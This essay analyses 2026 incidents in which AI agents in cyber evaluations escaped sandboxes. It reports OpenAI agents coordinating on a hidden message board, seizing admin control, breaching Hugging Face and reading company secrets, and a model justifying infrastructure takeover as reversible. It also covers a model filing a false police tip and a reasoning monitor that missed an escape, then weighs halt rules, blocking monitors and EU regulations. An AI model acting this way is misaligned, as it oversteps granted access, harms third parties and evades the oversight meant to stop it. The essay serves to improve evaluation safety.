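On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed the message board a month earlier, along with internet access that agents should not have had.

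The advice is understandable, because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, and staff who stopped it at every alarm would never get a result. But the server was not part of any task, and the agents were interfering with OpenAI's own equipment. A rule set beforehand could have made such interference a reason to stop the test, whatever the on-call staff thought of it.

A week later the server failed under the load from the agents' activity. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online the next day, with new restrictions on the requests agents could make to it.

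OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. Within about a day, agents got past the isolation again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

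An earlier halt might not have prevented the breach, which began six days after OpenAI interrupted its tests on 5 July. The repairs closed the hole that responders knew about, but the agents went back to the same kind of task with the same reasons to look for another. Some of them had also had practice, because OpenAI had trained them while the first message board was in use.

A better restart condition would have covered the agents' behaviour as well as the server. OpenAI could have restarted a few runs under constant watch and resumed the rest only if those agents stayed in their sandboxes. A small trial might have missed behaviour that appears only among many agents, so someone would have had to keep watching after the full restart.

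The full shutdown also took longer than the events of 19 July suggest. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of research models had shut down. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. It is now building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of workload. Without such a tool, the person with the authority to stop a test may not know everything that has to stop.

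### A fast halt after a late alarm

| Case | Trouble began | Evaluators noticed | Evaluators halted the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 17:37 UTC the same day |
| AISI | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Within an hour |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April onwards | 23–24 July | 23 July, after the runs had ended |
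| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Never; the run ended when the model used up its budget |

AISI halted its test fastest, but its speed made little difference because its agents had already been acting outside the scope for about three days before the alarm. An instant halt would have shortened the time out of scope by between 1% and 2%. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had internet access for eleven and a half days before the alert. An instant halt would have reduced their total time with access by about 2%, while earlier detection could have prevented nearly all of it. The first row of the table shows the opposite failure, in which OpenAI noticed within about a day but let the run continue for another eight.

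Harm doesn't build up evenly over time. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. An alarm a day after the first intrusion would have come after that stage was over. On 19 July, the hours after the alarm at OpenAI were among the most damaging to the company's own systems.

General security tools first detected the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, and Anthropic found its own by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. None of the three organizations first noticed a problem through a monitor built to watch the agents. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that reads a random tenth of its transcripts has a one in ten chance of finding a particular bad run, and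 by then it is too late to stop the run.

### Alerting a person or blocking the action

Both companies have since written new rules. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

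The second half seems the more important change, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue and pause it if they are unsure. In June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour's delay would have been acceptable in that case.

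In Anthropic's worst incident, malicious code ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, so a response that took an hour would have come too late. Anthropic now uses a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. The person no longer has to decide quickly, because the task has already stopped.

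A blocking monitor can stop only the behaviour it detects. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's incidents, the blocking ones caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic already understood those incidents, and the next one will be a harder test. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's new system also relies heavily on reading models' reasoning, so it may share this weakness. A simple rule, such as halting on any connection to an unlisted address, does not depend on the model's reasoning.

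Evaluators can use a sensitive trigger for stopping runs, because a false stop usually means repeating only one run. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 goes out of scope, roughly the upper limit that Irregular gives for its advanced simulations, and the monitor wrongly stops 1 in 100 ordinary runs. It would then stop about 100 in-scope runs for each one that went out of scope, and repeating them would add about 1% to the number of runs in the series. Biased scores are a bigger concern. The monitor will probably stop more of the runs in which a model is at its most inventive, and leaving those out would make the model look weaker than it is. Evaluators should therefore report stopped runs separately.

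Some stop rules, such as a limit on the effort spent on each task, need no detection. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. Each unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as each of the others. An effort limit would therefore end many runs before the agent starts looking for another way to finish.

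In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it turned to a real company. A limit of 1,500 actions would have prevented the attack, but it would also have hidden anything the model could achieve only with more actions. Evaluators who need to measure that have to rely on containment instead.

A time limit also has to stop the right machine. The 24-hour limit in the research model's test shut down the target but left the agent running.

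### What the EU requires when testers attack a bank

Banking regulators have dealt with a similar problem among human testers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires some banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate a plausible attacker on live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. A small "control team" inside the firm manages the test, and most other staff don't know about it.

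The head of the control team may suspend the test in exceptional circumstances, when it threatens data, equipment or important services at the bank, its suppliers, the firms it deals with or in the wider financial sector. If the test cannot otherwise continue, the supervising authority may, as a last resort, allow the testers and the bank's defenders to carry on by working together openly.

The power to stop therefore belongs to someone on the target's side, who knows the systems and would suffer any damage. AI evaluators cannot give strangers this power, because strangers don't know that a test is happening. Evaluators could at least publish the network addresses their tests use and a contact who answers at any hour, so that a puzzled administrator can find out whom to call. This would help less if an agent hid where its traffic came from, as AISI's agent did.

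The bank rules let the control team judge when to stop a test. That is reasonable when a few human testers work over many weeks and the control team can phone them. It suits AI agents less well, given how far OpenAI's agents got in half a day. But the European Commission also requires kill switches tied to the test's scope and dates. These can stop a tool when it leaves the permitted systems or when the test period ends, even if no one remembers to stop it. For AI agents, evaluators could use passwords and virtual machines that expire when the test ends.

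When testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning help or information that lets them continue along an attack path. For example, testers who have spent weeks failing to trick an employee into revealing a password might receive an ordinary employee's account so they can examine what an intruder could do with it. The rules allow this only when testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, for instance because time is short. The leg-up is therefore mainly a way to complete a test, and regulators did not design it as a gentler alternative to breaking in.

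AI evaluators have reason to use leg-ups more freely. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic tended to go astray when they were stuck, and giving an agent the missing password gets it unstuck while still allowing evaluators to test the later stages. Evaluators lose information about the stage they skip, so they have to record the help and not count the result as an unaided success. If the test is meant to show whether the model can get in at all, a leg-up defeats that purpose, and evaluators do better to end the run and record a failure.

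### What a repair can restore

Even a prompt halt leaves something behind, and the effects differ in how far anyone can undo them.

| Kind of effect | Examples from 2026 | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can be restored | Stolen passwords that owners can change; administrator accounts that agents created; files that AISI's agents left on GitHub | Little or nothing, if the owner finds everything |
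| Can only be compensated | Days that outsiders spent investigating and cleaning up; interrupted services | Lost time, which money may make up for |
| Cannot be recalled | Private code that agents copied; users' records that they read | Anyone with a copy may keep it |

The effects of a single password theft can range from easily reversed to permanent. The owner can change the password in a minute, but staff may then spend a week working out what the intruder did with it, and nobody can erase what the intruder learned from the files. When evaluators describe a test as reversible, they often mean only that they can restore the machines.

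Restoring the machines is hard. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. The day before, agents in a separate run had found access keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to regain administrator control. If a repair misses one key, it may therefore have to be started again. Under the bank rules, testers remove their backdoors, securely delete stolen passwords and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. Human testers can list those accounts from their notes, but after an agent's run someone has to reconstruct the list from the logs.

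A stolen password keeps working until its owner learns of the theft and changes it. Hugging Face had found its intruder itself and already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI called. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July but did not contact the organizations until 27 July. Evaluators planning a risky test should therefore specify in the plan who will contact outsiders and how soon.

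An evaluator can delete its own copies of copied data and ask others to delete theirs, which limits the harm but does not undo it. OpenAI's agents, for example, placed some of Hugging Face's private data in public storage, where others might have found it. While searching for answers, the agents also copied private files from CyberGym, the benchmark that evaluators were using. If such files reach a model's training data, evaluators can no longer use the benchmark to measure what that model can do unaided, and the only remedy is for its makers to write new tasks.

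An agent can also use reversibility as an excuse for intrusive actions. In one passage that Anthropic describes, its research model defended taking over exposed cloud infrastructure partly on the grounds that this would be "harmless and reversible", though the infrastructure's owner might have disagreed. Evaluators should decide before a test which actions count as reversible and prohibit the rest, instead of leaving an agent to classify actions during the test.

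### A false tip to the police

The tests in Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures were milder than hacking exercises. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and it filled in the site's form.

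The tip said the sender remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text and not trying to deceive anyone.

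During an automated test by Anthropic, an AI model submitted a false homicide tip to a Philadelphia tip site, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic ended the test and added a further check for future ones.

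The police can delete a false tip from a database at any time. But if detectives had acted on this one, they would have lost hours that Anthropic could have paid for, though not given back, and they might have questioned an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. A spam filter prevented this, without any action by Anthropic. The tip shows that a test can be dangerous even if it requires no hacking skill, because submitting a form on a public page can lead other people to act.

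In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model mistakenly submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. An instruction to stop before the last step works poorly if the agent has to guess which step is last. A browser that intercepts every submission and returns an imitation confirmation page would show just as well whether the model meant to submit the form.

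Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets a stricter standard. It allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them, provided that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants can withdraw at any time and ask for the deletion of their data. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately, suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends this way.

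This works well for a system that recommends whether to grant someone a benefit, because an official can ignore the recommendation, but an agent that sends a form has already acted. Article 60 does not govern ordinary capability tests of such agents, but evaluators could borrow its standard by having software hold an agent's outgoing actions until somebody approves them. Approval would slow a test, so evaluators might require it only for actions that reach real people or cannot be undone.

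Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations in response to its findings. An earlier cutoff had covered only cyber evaluations and some others it considered high-risk. The new cutoff lasts until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal, the measures blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them.

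This is a better restart condition than a date, because testing resumes only when the safeguards work. But "reliably" needs to be defined numerically. If a monitor catches all 300 independent staged attempts, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of similar attempts. A handful of old cases is too few to support such a claim, and even 300 attempts provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has staged.

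Cutting off internet access also limits which evaluations developers can run, because the public benchmarks they use to compare how well models search the web normally run on the live internet. Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

### Waiting for better information

Evaluators have a reason to delay a test that may do something irreversible if they expect to know more soon. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Planners who preserve the area this year can still develop it next year, but planners who develop it now cannot undo that if they later learn it was worth more untouched. If they compare only today's expected benefits and costs, they overlook the value of being able to use what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed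 that this value counts against developing now, even for planners who are not averse to risk.

Suppose a live test would produce information worth 6 units. It is equally likely to do no harm or 10 units of irreversible harm, because nobody yet knows whether the agent can reach a fragile system. Running it now has an expected value of 6 − 5 = 1. If the evaluators wait for a security review that shows which case is true, they can run the test only if it is harmless, which has an expected value of half of 6, or 3. Waiting therefore gains 2 units, minus any value lost to the delay. If each week of delay loses 0.4 units, evaluators should wait for any review that takes less than five weeks.

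If evaluators could completely undo the 10 units of harm, losing only 1 unit in the process, running the test immediately would have an expected value of 5.5. They would run it whatever the review found, so waiting would gain nothing. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for tests that may expose private data and weakest for those that may only crash a machine with a good backup.

The new information also has to come from somewhere other than the risky test. If evaluators can learn what an agent would do on a live network only by putting it on one, they will learn nothing by waiting. Usually they can learn something in other ways, such as by attacking their own sandbox, running a closed version of the test first or mapping what the agent could reach. Between 5 and 7 July, for example, OpenAI had just discovered that its agents could take over an internal server, and it could have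 learned more about the risk of restarting by studying how they had cooperated.

People who favour testing promptly reply that delay can also cause harm, because a model may reach the public before anyone has tested it. This harm may be irreversible too, since a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. An evaluator who refuses every irreversible risk in testing may therefore allow a larger one after release.

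The strength of this reply depends mainly on whether the release waits for the test. If the release is postponed too, the company loses sales and customers go without a useful product, but the public does not face an untested model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model while it reconsidered its safety practices. If the release date is fixed, postponing the test removes a safeguard. Evaluators should then run whatever sealed tests they can before the release and press for a later date if those are not enough. An unreleased model can still pose dangers, since employees and automated systems inside the company may already be using it.

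The pauses of 2026 suggest that stopping tests can cause only a modest delay. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, restarted the internal ones after a short break and had resumed the external ones by 31 August, so no pause lasted six weeks. In that time it built its blocking monitor, moved its riskier cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and wrote rules for outside evaluators. A public institute such as AISI may find it harder to wait, because governments need its results on models that people can already use, but it can still run a closed range while it repairs an open one.
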